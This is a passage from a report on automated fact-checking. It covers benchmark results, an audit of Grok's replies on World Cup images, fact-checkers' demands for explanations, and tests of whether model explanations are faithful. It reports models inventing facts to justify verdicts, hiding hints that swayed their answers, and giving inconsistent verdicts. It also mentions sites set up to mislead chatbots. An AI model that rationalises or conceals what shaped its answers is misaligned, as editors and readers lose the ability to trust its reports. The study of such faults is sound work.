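The shared tasks make searching easier than it is in a newsroom. The organisers gave each team a collection of web pages for every claim, about 1,000 pages in 2025, and made sure it included the documents people had used to settle the claim. Akhtar and colleagues looked at 20 claims to see how hard it would be to find complete evidence without that help. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six claims, using questions written by a program found it for nine, and using questions written by people found it for 16.

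In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had the same model check the same 293 claims twice. It first searched small collections of passages that annotators had already picked out, then the full sources (about 20 million Wikipedia passages, or the complete archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim). Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full sources, depending on the set of claims, and letting the model plan further searches did not recover the loss. The model was small, with nine billion parameters, and a stronger one might lose less. But the experiment gives good reason to suspect that any score from a small, prepared collection is too high.

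The model made mistakes even when the system retrieved the right passage. One claim stated that the American holiday Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence that contradicted this, and the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but the model then gave the verdict "supported". A safety rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. An accuracy score alone would count this as one more error and give a developer no reason to look for a cause beyond the search.

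In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's test of 15 models, reported in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, standard models did poorly on claims PolitiFact had checked, and models built to reason at length did little better. Web search improved results only moderately. PolitiFact's verdicts were online, so the models' difficulty was partly in finding or using an answer that already existed.

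### Grok at the World Cup

Most people who ask a machine to check a claim use a chatbot rather than a research system. On X, they can tag the platform's own chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether it is real. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), an audit by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén, examined 766 queries about 46 viral items from the football World Cup, all on posts published between June 13 and July 20, 2026.

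The researchers made 556 of the queries themselves. Of these, 278 asked Grok whether an item was real, and it replied to 107 (38.5 percent). The other 278 asked for the source of its answer, and it replied to 41. The reply rate fell from 54.9 percent for posts from June to 25.6 percent for posts from July, and the researchers could not determine why. They added 210 replies that Grok had given to other users, for a total of 317 replies on whether something was true.

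Maldita.es compared these 317 replies with its own published fact-checks and found that 190 were correct (59.9 percent), 85 were incorrect (26.8 percent) and 42 were partly correct (13.2 percent). A few items accounted for many of the replies, so the researchers also averaged the share of correct replies across items, which gave 66.8 percent.

The average combines very different accuracy rates for different formats. Grok was right in 69 of 72 replies (95.8 percent) about written claims, including claims in screenshots or with a picture attached. It was right in 121 of 245 replies (49.4 percent) about whether images and videos were authentic. In 81 of the 127 replies that were wrong or partly wrong, Grok failed to recognise that someone had edited the content or made it with AI. For example, it said that an AI-generated video of a dog in a Brazil shirt seemed real.

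Grok's verdicts also changed from one reply to the next. According to Laboratorio de Periodismo's *Grok falla en la mitad de las verificaciones de imágenes y vídeos* (2026), which gives further results from the audit, 38 items received more than one reply. For 24 of them, some replies were correct and others were wrong or partly wrong, and for 16 Grok gave directly opposite verdicts. In under six hours, and before any fact-checker had published on them, it called edited photographs of the French footballer Kylian Mbappé authentic three times, then edited, then authentic again. In other replies it mistook the retouching for a skin condition and recommended products to treat it.

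Pavlíček and colleagues also found that a model could return different verdicts for the same request, and that running everything on a single copy of the model reduced the variation. An accuracy score of 60 percent could therefore come from a system that is always right about the same 60 percent of items, or from one that is right about each item 60 percent of the time. Grok partly resembles the second system, so two users who asked about the same post could get opposite answers. Asking each question only once in a test would not reveal this.

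Users could seldom check the answers, because only three of the 358 replies linked to the specific document that would confirm Grok's answer. Grok was also not appreciably more accurate when a fact-check had already been published. This is surprising because Grok has access to the web, and returning an existing check should be the easiest part of the job.

The audit is strong evidence about viral images at a major event. It can't show Grok's error rate on everything people ask, because fact-checkers had selected the items and most were false or misleading. Grok never replied about four of the items, and the 317 replies concern only the other 42, so one much-discussed picture can shift the totals. The organisation that supplied the correct answers also does the same work that Grok was automating, although anyone can read its checks and dispute them.

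Because so much of the sample was false, a program that called every image fake might well have beaten 49.4 percent, but it would be useless because it would reject all genuine footage. Grok also sometimes rejected genuine footage. It said a real video of Barcelona's Torre Glòries lit up in the colours of the Spanish flag was false, and cited a user-written note that did not appear on the post. In March, according to an opinion column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), it wrongly identified the EFE news agency's video of a bombed girls' school in Iran as an old clip from Kabul. A sample with few genuine items cannot show how often this happens, but in an ordinary feed, where most footage may be genuine, wrong "fake" verdicts could easily outnumber the right ones.

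Other chatbots make similar mistakes. For an analysis in August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation, on subjects including wars and AI-generated images, both before and after it had published its own articles. Publishing a fact-check therefore does not reliably correct chatbots' answers.

### Why images are harder

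A written claim contains words to search for, but a photograph usually shows no date, place or photographer, so a checker has to find out where it came from. The standard method is reverse image search, which takes a picture and returns pages that contain the same picture or similar ones. Fact-checkers had used it on 67.3 percent of the claims in Cao and colleagues' test set. A single search engine may find nothing, so one team added a second.

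Reverse image search works well when someone presents an old photograph as new, because earlier copies exist. Newly generated images and newly taken photographs both lack earlier copies, so a failed search can't distinguish them, and the system has to judge from the picture itself. The World Cup replies suggest that such judgments can be very unreliable. Grok gave a verdict in 37 of them despite warning that synthetic images are hard to identify, and 23 of those verdicts were wrong or partly wrong.

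Professionals don't have a reliable test either. European Broadcasting Union (EBU) Spotlight's *World Cup 2026* describes a suspicious image of fans at a match. Journalists replayed the broadcast and found the real shot near the end of the first half. The German outlet ZDFheute then ran the image through tools that look for watermarks, hidden signals that some AI companies build into their output, and found one from OpenAI, so someone had used the company's software to alter a real picture. The tools from Google and OpenAI detect only material from their own systems, so an image without a watermark may still come from another company's software. The recording of the match was the strongest evidence, but most images have no such recording.

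Finding an image's origin may be a large part of the difficulty. The store for the 2026 shared task included pages from reverse image searches, and with these pages the winning system scored 0.57 on claims about the media itself, slightly higher than its 0.54 on claims about events. Images are too common to ignore. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80 percent of the claims fact-checkers encounter online combine text with images or other media.

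### Languages other than English

Warren and colleagues say that weaker performance on claims in other languages is an acknowledged problem and that progress on it has been slow. It is hard to say how large the gap is. To measure it, researchers would have to give one system the same claims in several languages, then work out whether any difference came from how well the model processed the language or from the evidence it could find. Smaller languages have fewer news sites, online official documents and published fact-checks, so a system could interpret a claim correctly and still find nothing to check it against.

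Grok's 95.8 percent on written claims, in an audit by a Spanish organisation, doesn't show that automated fact-checking is accurate across languages. The claims were about the World Cup, one of the most heavily reported events in the world, and a system can find a match result in almost any language. A claim about a district hospital, in a language with two or three news sites, would be much harder to check. A newsroom working in such a language has little reason to assume that accuracy figures from English apply to it.

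### Scores that depend on the model and the date

NewsGuard, a company that tracks unreliable news sources, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, the chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the time in August 2024 and never a year later. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated false information almost doubled, to 35 percent. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites, including some that propagandists had set up to mislead them. A newer version of a product may therefore be more useful but also wrong more often.

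Accuracy also depends on who developed the chatbot and what the claim is about. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53 percent of the time. An editor covering Taiwan would not have seen that weakness in a general accuracy score.

A bigger model does not necessarily help. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the much smaller open model in the winning system of 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system's score fell from 33 to 27 percent. They had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, and both models are now old, so the result is better evidence about the fit between a model and the steps around it than about what current models can do.

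The most optimistic recent account is Caulfield's. He refined those steps over many attempts, tuning his agent on a couple of hundred examples before it checked the 82 photographs from X overnight, and he judged the results far beyond what almost any person could do. Many of the checks succeeded because the agent found that somebody had already investigated the same picture or an earlier version of it. Caulfield graded the work himself, so his account is weaker evidence than a blind comparison with professionals would be. Still, Grok's 49.4 percent is a poor guide to what such an agent can do, because Grok answers in a public thread within moments, while Caulfield's agent had a whole night and a procedure designed for photographs.

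## What must an explanation contain for an editor to use it?

An explanation must give the grounds for a verdict in a form an editor can check, because she can't tell from an overall accuracy figure whether a particular verdict is right. If 88 of every 100 "supported" verdicts are right, as in RealTiCheck's live test, she still has to check the grounds for the one on her screen to find out whether it is among the other 12.

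Warren and colleagues asked fact-checkers what an explanation should contain. In June and July 2024, they interviewed ten professionals for an hour each, three in Poland and the others in Argentina, India, Ireland, Nigeria, Ukraine, the United States and Zimbabwe. Each fact-checker talked through a claim they had recently checked, then described what they would want a tool to tell them at every step.

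### What fact-checkers ask for at each step

The interviewees wanted the least explanation from tools that find claims. A poor suggestion wastes only a few moments of a fact-checker's time, and most interviewees had never thought much about how these tools work. A Nigerian journalist had formed a theory of how Full Fact's tool works by watching what it selected, mostly sentences with figures or with words like "highest" and "lowest". If the tool showed which words led it to select a sentence, he wouldn't have to guess. But this wouldn't reveal a bias towards selecting claims from one party, because each suggestion might still look reasonable. An editor would have to compare several weeks of suggestions to notice.

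When a tool gathers evidence, fact-checkers want to know why it considers a document relevant, which passage matters and how credible the source is. They asked for little more, because they would read the documents anyway. An American journalist said she would open every source before using a tool's account of it.

The stakes are highest when a tool judges the claim, because the newsroom will publish the verdict. At this stage, the interviewees wanted to see the evidence used, the reasoning that connects it to the verdict, and the causes of any doubt.

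The explanation fact-checkers need for a published article depends on the verdict. If a claim is false, they explain how they know, where the error came from and what is true instead. A misleading claim takes longer because they have to supply the missing context. When they can't verify a claim, some drop the story, while others publish whatever they found. One Polish fact-checker said, "The lack of information is also information." Automated systems tend to produce the same kind of explanation for every verdict.

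### Why, how and who

Warren and colleagues sort the demands on a machine's verdict into why, how and who.

An explanation must show the specific evidence that led to the verdict. A Polish fact-checker who examines suspicious videos wanted timestamps and screenshots of the moments that pointed to manipulation, because she could check them quickly and show them to her readers. For the claim that seven million patients are waiting for treatment, the equivalent would be the sentence in the health service's definitions that allows one patient to be counted as several cases. If the explanation only linked to a long statistical report, the editor would have to find that sentence herself.

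The "how" is the way the system reached its verdict, including the searches it made, the sources it checked and its reasons for choosing some over others. The interviewees wanted this explained in terms they used in their own work. One tool had come with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which the American journalist could not follow, although she considered herself fairly technical for a journalist. She would have understood a note that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down by certain keywords. Such a note is useful only if it is accurate, and she worried that a tool might make up an account of its method.

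The "who" covers the people behind the system and the data they trained it on. Seven of the ten said they needed this to know when to rely on a tool. The Nigerian journalist had found that transcription tools could not handle his accent, and information about the training data might have warned him. A Ukrainian journalist also wanted to know about the founders, their finances and how they had tested the product. An editor needs most of this only once, when the newsroom adopts the tool, but the "why" and the "how" change with every claim.

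### A check that others can repeat

A list of reasons can persuade readers without letting anyone repeat the check. One Polish fact-checker said his readers should be able to follow every step, including which website to open, which database to search and which page to turn to. Some fact-checkers elsewhere avoid paid tools because readers could not use them to repeat the check.

A program that may answer differently each time can still meet the requirement that a fact-check be repeatable. If it lists the documents and passages it used, a reader can follow the argument by hand, even if the program would search differently tomorrow.

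For many newsrooms these are obligations as well as preferences. *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network, requires members to make their steps repeatable, use the best available primary sources, and check each key element of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. Members must also present evidence on both sides and disclose any interests that might have influenced a source. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has similar rules in its *Code of Standards*, and adds that members must define their rating systems and take care not to overstate conclusions. Both codes make an exception for sources whose safety is at risk. An editor at a member organisation therefore can't publish a system's verdict without this material, and her staff have to redo the search if the system doesn't supply it.

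The codes also call for organisations to disclose their main funders and the backgrounds of key staff. Interviewees who want to know who made a tool are therefore asking for the same kind of information that they already have to give readers about their own organisations.

Several named sources are of little use if they all copied the same report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how language models respond to repeated reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, accepted 6 percent of false claims about familiar facts when it saw only the claim, 31 percent when it also saw three copies of one supporting report, and 51 percent when the three reports used different wording. Its acceptance of true updates rose by similar amounts, so the model was responding to repetition without being able to tell good reports from bad. An explanation that lists three newspapers should therefore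 make clear whether they did their own reporting. *GauntletScore* (2026) presents a system that counts evidence from a shared origin only once and keeps a record linking each verdict to stored answers and source passages.

Fact-checkers also want to know what a system failed to find. When the Ukrainian journalist could not verify a figure, she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic. If a tool reported what it couldn't find, she would know whom to call. This demand may be the hardest to meet, because the systems in the AVeriTeC competition rarely detected when their evidence was insufficient.

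Finally, they want reasons for uncertainty. Several interviewees did not know how to read a certainty score. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another said a bare 70 percent would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome the figure if the tool added a reason, for example that a key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. With that reason, unlike the number alone, he would know to look for a better report. The Indian fact-checker felt surer after seeing a detection tool's score, so opinions differ, but his case gives little reason to leave out the reasons for uncertainty.

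### How much ten interviews can tell

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers, which is enough to show that a need exists and why someone has it, but not how common it is. Eight of the ten talked about explaining uncertainty. Even in a random sample of fact-checkers, that result would be consistent with a true share from about 44 to 97 percent, and these ten were volunteers. The researchers' call for participants drew 31 genuine replies and more than 200 spurious ones, and they interviewed only in English. Most of the interviewees worked for independent fact-checking organisations, so an editor who checks her own reporters' copy may have somewhat different needs.

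Warren and colleagues report that no new themes appeared after the eighth interview. This suggests that the interviews covered the range of answers from people like these, but it is weaker evidence about people who did not volunteer. One remedy is a follow-up survey. *Automated, not Automatic* used one to test the most significant problems that Central European fact-checkers raised in interviews, and received 24 responses from 20 countries.

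The interviewees also had to imagine tools that mostly did not exist, and people may ask for a full search record but never open it. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) note in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* that fact-checking organisations are increasingly adopting AI, so many fact-checkers now have more experience with it. Still, the demands for named evidence and repeatable steps don't depend on the opinions of ten interviewees, because both professional codes include them.

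### The researchers' criteria

Kotonya and Toni (2020) proposed eight properties of a good explanation in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, five years before Warren and colleagues published their interviews. They took seven from general requirements for explaining machine learning and one, impartiality, from writing about journalism. They then checked whether the designs of ten systems addressed each property at all, without judging how well.

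| Property | Meaning in fact-checking | Systems that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Corrects the claim or shows which part is wrong | 0 of 10 |
| Causal | Rests on a model of cause and effect | 0 of 10 |
| Coherent | Fits what the user already knows, at least the laws of nature | 3 of 10 |
| Context-full | Appears with enough context to understand it | 10 of 10 |
| Interactive | Lets the user give feedback | 2 of 10 |
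| Impartial | Keeps bias in the evidence out of the explanation | 2 of 10 |
| Parsimonious | Leaves out redundant text | 7 of 10 |
| Chronological | Takes account of when someone made the claim and what was known then | 0 of 10 |

The counts are out of date, and a current language model can easily write a correction or answer a follow-up question. The list is still useful, but it has gaps. An explanation could have all eight properties without naming a search term, stating that evidence was missing or giving a reason for doubt. Kotonya and Toni partly address these gaps elsewhere in the same paper, where they call for systems to explain why a claim is unverifiable, and to explain the whole process as well as the final prediction. But neither is on the list, so a developer who worked through it would miss both.

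Warren and colleagues found some support for the list, since their interviewees also cared about context, logical order and bias. The list improves on the three questions of why, how and who, none of which addresses dates directly. Dates matter because a correct figure from March can look wrong in June. Combining the two sets of demands with the professional codes gives a workable list of contents, shown here with invented details for the waiting-list claim.

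| What the explanation should contain | Waiting-list example |
|---|---|
| The specific evidence for the verdict | The sentence defining a case |
| Named and dated sources, primary where possible | The health service's own figures for the month of the interview, with a link |
| Searches made, and sources checked and rejected | The search terms, and three articles rejected for repeating the politician's figure |
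| Gaps in the evidence | No count of individual patients for that month |
| Reasons for uncertainty | The health service may revise the latest figures |
| The makers and the training data | The developer, its funders and the languages the tool handles well |

### Short or complete, label or sentence

An editor on deadline also needs the explanation to be short. The system built by Altoe and colleagues can read 100 pages for a single claim, and few people would want an account of every page. Kotonya and Toni value brevity, but Warren and colleagues conclude that a short explanation should still include the details someone needs to repeat a check.

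Fact-checkers write articles that are tidier than their research and leave out the dead ends. At one Polish organisation, articles open with a short list of arguments that must lead to the verdict, and if they don't, the team keeps working. A reader seldom needs to know about the dead ends, but an editor checking an automated verdict does, because the system may have gone wrong by rejecting the one source that mattered. A sensible design would put a short argument at the top and the full search record underneath for anyone who doubts the argument.

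Verdicts involve a similar trade-off. A label such as "false" is quick to read and easy to remember, but it can't show which part of a claim is wrong. One Polish editor would rather have readers remember a sentence, for example, that a claim goes against the most recent reports. He also warned that a loaded verb in such a sentence can slant the verdict in a way that a standard label can't.

Labels are convenient for developers because a program can score them automatically. According to Warren and colleagues, researchers often exclude organisations that don't use labels from their data, or merge awkward categories, for instance by changing both "mixture" and "unproven" to "not enough information". A claim with good evidence on both sides then gets the same verdict as a claim with no good evidence. An explanation has to make clear which of the two applies, so that the editor knows whether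 to report a dispute or keep looking for evidence.

### One claim, explained three ways

An example from a 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues shows how much explanations can differ. The claim is that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. A language model received the claim and two short documents, and returned the verdict "False" with 31 percent certainty. The researchers count this verdict as correct.

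The first document is an article about a meme that attributes the claim to a Canadian professor. According to the article, the meme omits most of the original passage, which explains that a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as it took to make, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The second document is a single sentence denying that turbines take more energy to make than they produce in their working lives.

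**The bare verdict.** All participants could open the two documents, but for some the explanation was just a sentence repeating the verdict and the number. According to the instructions, a high score meant high confidence that the verdict was correct, so 31 percent would suggest that the system was probably wrong. But the researchers based the score on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the options. The score can't be the probability the model gave to "False", because the model had three options, including "not enough information", and the likeliest of three must have a probability of at least a third. If the researchers subtracted the entropy, as a share of its maximum, from 1, a model that gave "False" about 74 percent and split the rest evenly would score 31 percent. An editor could easily discard a verdict that the model strongly favoured.

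Other participants saw an explanation of the verdict in three numbered points, with quotations from both documents. An editor can test the verdict against one of these quotations, the passage about good and bad sites. The claim contains the word "could", and according to the article, a badly placed windmill could fail to repay the energy used to build it. The explanation instead refutes the stronger claim that all windmills fail to do so. This sentence would serve readers better than "False": "A windmill on a bad site may never repay the energy used to build it, but one on a good site can do so within about three years."

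The explanation also presents the article's paraphrase as the original quotation. An editor who copied it could attribute a journalist's words to the professor. The editor would need the original text to catch the error, which is why fact-checkers insist on primary sources.

**The explanation of the uncertainty.** A third group saw reasons for the 31 percent. The researchers produced them with CLUE, a method from *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) that finds passages where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, then has the model explain how these affect its certainty. Human raters found CLUE's explanations more helpful and informative than those from ordinary prompting, but in this case the reasons are poor. The system became more certain because the article's headline denies that a professor made the claim, although the claim could be true even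 if he didn't make it. It became less certain because the same headline repeats the claim in order to deny it. The last reason is that "expended to" resembles "invested in building". None of the three reasons concerns the windmill's location, which is the best reason for doubt in either document.

| What the explanation should contain | Bare verdict | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
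|---|---|---|---|
| Specific evidence | No | Yes, from both documents | Partly, phrases from one document |
| Named and dated sources, primary where possible | No | No | No |
| Searches and rejected sources | No | No | No |
| Gaps in the evidence | No | No | No |
| Reasons for uncertainty | No, only a number | No | Yes, but poor ones |
| Makers and training data | No | No | No |

Four of the six rows are empty for all three versions, partly because of the experiment's design. Warren and colleagues removed the names of sources so that participants' opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results, and they supplied the documents themselves, so the model had no searches to report. A newsroom tool would have to name its sources and report its searches. It would also need better evidence, because both documents comment on the claim at second hand. An editor would want a study that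 measures the energy used to build a turbine and the energy it produces, and that states the turbine's location and expected lifetime.

### What 103 journalists thought of full explanations

The system built by Altoe and colleagues comes much closer to covering the list. Besides the finished article, it shows the output of each step, including the title and date of every page it retrieved. Users can see and change the list of websites it ignores. An answer of "unverified" also indicates a gap, although the system does not explain any uncertainty about its final verdict.

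Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 journalists, 93 percent of whom had experience of fact-checking, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The journalists read a description of the system's process, with a diagram and a worked example, and rated how explainable, transparent and trustworthy it was. They then rated material the system had produced for five claims, including its questions, some of its answers and its summaries. The researchers told participants the study was about fact-checking in general so that opinions about AI would not affect the ratings.

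Average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 3.39, for how well the facts in the system's summaries matched those in professionals' summaries, to 3.86, for the system's questions. Altoe and colleagues stress that large majorities gave favourable ratings, but they count "adequate", the middle of the scale, as favourable. Of the participants, 83.1 percent rated the transparency of source selection and checking adequate or better, but only 38 percent rated it high or exceptional. Written comments also focused on sources. Participants wanted clear criteria for choosing them and judging their bias, which a list of links does not provide.

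In 60 percent of evaluations, participants found the system's summary more credible and rigorous than one by a professional fact-checker, and in another 21 percent they found the two equal. Yet they thought the facts in the two summaries matched in only 67 percent of evaluations. If these figures all cover the same evaluations, then in at least 14 percent of them a participant rated the system's summary as no less credible than the professional's while finding that their facts did not match. The professional may sometimes have been wrong, but a summary can seem credible for reasons other than its facts.

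Ratings like these measure opinions of an explanation, but a newsroom also needs to know what its editors would do with one. Participants did not have to repeat a search, find an error or decide whether to publish a verdict. Altoe and colleagues also had no comparison group that saw a bare verdict or a weaker explanation, so we can't tell from the scores which parts of the material helped. An editor could also give the top rating to a clear, thorough explanation of a wrong verdict, and that would have counted as a success.

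## Does the explanation give the system's real reasons?

The 103 journalists who rated Altoe and colleagues' system could judge whether its explanations made sense, but not whether they described how the system had reached its verdicts. An explanation is plausible if it seems coherent and convincing to a person, and faithful if it reports what produced the verdict. If a councillor opposes a new road because it would pass his house, but tells voters he is worried about wildlife, his explanation is plausible but not faithful.

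An unfaithful explanation can hide a fault from an editor. Suppose a system calls the claim about seven million patients false only because it has learned that politicians' round numbers are usually wrong, but its explanation quotes the health service's definition of a case. The editor sees a correct verdict and a good argument, but not the shortcut, which will produce wrong verdicts on other claims.

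### How systems produce explanations

Of the ten systems that Kotonya and Toni surveyed in 2020, six used attention to select words or passages to highlight. Attention is the set of weights with which a neural network combines information from different parts of a text. Using it to explain a verdict assumes that a word with a large weight had a large effect on that verdict, which researchers dispute. Other methods delete a word, run the system again and measure how much the verdict's probability changes. But a single word often means little by itself. In the waiting-list claim, "patients" is a problem only because the official document counts "cases". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that highlight pairs of phrases, one from the claim and one from the evidence.

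Two of the ten systems applied rules to a database of simple facts. The explanation for a claim about a man called Michael White listed his occupation at the University of Texas at Austin and his studies at Abilene Christian University and Yale Divinity School. Listing the rules is a faithful explanation if the system used them to reach its verdict. But the method assumes that the database is correct and that the claim fits the database's format, which greatly limits what the system can check.

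A system can also explain a verdict by pointing to similar claims that fact-checkers have already settled, usually those with the closest embeddings. This assumes that similar claims deserve the same verdict, but a claim about "seven million cases" and one about "seven million patients" are similar and deserve different verdicts. If the system didn't base its verdict on the earlier claims, they only illustrate the verdict and aren't the reasons for it.

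A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would flip the verdict. To find it, a program alters the input a little at a time and reruns the system until the verdict changes. For the waiting-list claim, it might find that replacing "patients" with "cases" turns "false" into "true". That would describe the system's behaviour and usefully correct the claim, but it wouldn't explain why the word mattered. The method assumes that the altered text still makes sense. None of the ten systems used it, but Kotonya and Toni suggested it for unverifiable claims, where the explanation would identify the missing evidence.

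The remaining two systems summarised the evidence. In one version, developers trained the program that wrote the summary separately from the program that gave the verdict. This assumes that the sentences most worth summarising are the ones that affected the verdict, but the verdict program may have relied on something else.

In most current systems, a language model writes the explanation in its own words, and may do so before, after or together with the verdict. Many models also produce visible reasoning, known as chain of thought, before they answer. Treating any of this text as the real reasons assumes that a model can report accurately on its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this assumption is doubtful, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about how it reached that answer.

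### A justification for either verdict

A language model can write a fluent justification for a verdict it would not have chosen. Devasier (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, using claims from AVeriTeC and a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text gradually instead of writing from left to right. Devasier could therefore hold a wrong verdict in place while the model wrote the justification around it.

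When the model had to justify a wrong verdict, its justification contradicted that verdict and supported the right one in 44 percent of cases. In the other 56 percent, it defended the wrong verdict, mostly through bad logic but sometimes with invented facts. For example, when "refuted" was the fixed verdict for the true claim that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the United States Supreme Court on October 26, 2020, the model wrote that the date was wrong and that she was confirmed on September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

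Making a model give its reasons before its verdict can make the verdict less accurate. When Devasier held back the verdict until the model had written most of its justification, accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent. The model had often reached the right verdict early, then changed it as mistakes accumulated in its text. When given the faulty justifications and asked only for a verdict, the model was 57 percent accurate, compared with 97 percent when given justifications written by people. This shows that the text affected the verdict, so an explanation can be a real cause of a verdict even if it doesn't justify it well.

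These percentages come from one small model of an unusual type, whose justifications were limited to about 48 words or word fragments. They show that a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is correct, but not how often a current commercial model would generate a justification for a wrong one.

### Removing the evidence

Researchers can test whether cited evidence affected a verdict by taking it away. Suppose a system gives "false" a probability of 0.90 for the waiting-list claim and cites the definition of a case. A researcher deletes the definition, runs the system again and gets 0.35. The fall is the citation's comprehensiveness:

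0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

She then restores the definition, deletes everything else and gets 0.85. The fall this time is its sufficiency:

0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

A faithful citation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score close to zero, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. Here the system depended heavily on the definition and little else. If deleting the definition had left the probability at 0.88, and keeping only the definition had lowered it to 0.40, the system would have based its verdict mainly on something it had not cited.

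Comprehensiveness can understate a document's influence when another document contains the same information. Suppose a letter from a statistician also explains that one patient can account for several cases. The probability of "false" is 0.50 with neither document, 0.85 with only the definition, 0.80 with only the letter and 0.90 with both. Deleting the definition when both are present lowers the probability by only 0.10, because the letter contains the same information, but adding the definition when neither is present raises it by 0.35.

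A method called SHAP deals with this by averaging a document's effect over different combinations of evidence. The definition's contribution is (0.35 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.225, and the letter's is (0.30 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.175. Adding both to the starting value of 0.50 gives 0.90, so the method accounts for the whole probability.

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, applied SHAP and a similar method to fact-checking systems, testing up to 500 combinations of evidence for each claim. One system, a small program trained to give a verdict and mark the useful evidence, depended very little on that evidence. Its verdicts came mostly from a baseline that stayed the same whatever evidence it received. That baseline could reflect the claim's wording or the program's general tendencies. Another small program seemed on some claims to answer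 "supported" whenever it found nothing to refute them, though a reader of its supporting documents would have had no reason to suspect this.

Bussotti and colleagues also asked large language models to list the evidence they had found useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was especially good at separating relevant from irrelevant evidence. But a model that can recognise relevant evidence can list it whether or not it affected the verdict. Checking whether it did would have taken hundreds of extra runs per claim, which was impractical with a commercial service.

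Deletion tests can also mislead, because removing a passage may leave text that no longer reads naturally. A system may then change its verdict because the text is broken, even if it never relied on the passage.

### Changing the input

In other tests, researchers add something to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. In the simplest version, they insert a word into the claim. If the verdict changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

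To test whether a model's visible reasoning gives its real reasons, researchers often add a hint to a question. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. It starts with questions the model answers correctly, adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switches on 100 questions and acknowledges the hint's influence on 40, it scores 40 percent. Something similar could happen in a newsroom if an editor typed "The minister is wrong about this, isn't he?" and the system agreed with her but cited only documents as its reasons.

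*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The average was 53.9 percent for hints that encouraged a model to agree with someone else's opinion, which are the closest to the editor's question. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

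Many products show users only the final answer, which is less informative than the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88 percent of them, but the final answer mentioned it in only 33 percent. The study searched for keywords, and reasoning can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer, so the 88 percent figure probably overstates how faithful the reasoning is. Still, the gap suggests that a tool that hides the reasoning may remove the only sign that something other than the evidence affected the verdict.

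These were exam questions rather than fact-checks, and the results depend on how researchers score them. Three ways of scoring the same cases in Young's data gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. A model may also leave out a hint simply because it has limited room to write. Sun reports an experiment that trained models to improve on one measure of faithfulness at a time, then scored them on six. Improvement on one measure often didn't carry over to others, so the measures don't all capture the same thing. No one has an independent record of a model's true reasons, so researchers can't use one to settle which measure is best.

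### Explaining uncertainty with CLUE

CLUE, the method behind the uncertainty explanation in the windmill example, explains both a model's verdict and how certain the model is. It first measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for "supported", "refuted" and "neutral". It then uses the model's attention to find pairs of strongly linked phrases, either between the claim and a document or between two documents. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE adds the three most important pairs to the original model's instructions, and that model gives its verdict and describes how the agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. One variant also reduces the model's attention to all text outside these pairs while it writes.

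*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* tested faithfulness by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the input, measuring how much each insertion changed the entropy, and checking whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention words more often when they change the entropy more. With ordinary prompting, explanations mentioned such words less often for all three main models and both sets of claims, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.03. CLUE raised the correlations to between 0.005 and 0.10.

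The improvement is consistent, but CLUE's explanations are still only loosely tied to what changes a model's certainty, since a perfect correlation would be 1. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones might do better. The variant that reduced attention to other text was more faithful, but the 12 human raters slightly preferred the other, possibly because the selected phrases were sometimes fragments that led to awkward sentences. Developers who try to improve explanations only by asking people which ones they prefer could therefore make them less faithful.

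CLUE's reasons in the windmill example were poor but could still be faithful. If the article's headline did affect the model's certainty, an editor who knew this could give the score less weight. A more sensible explanation made up afterwards would hide the problem. But with correlations this low, she could not be confident that the headline was the real cause.

### Do the cited pages support the text?

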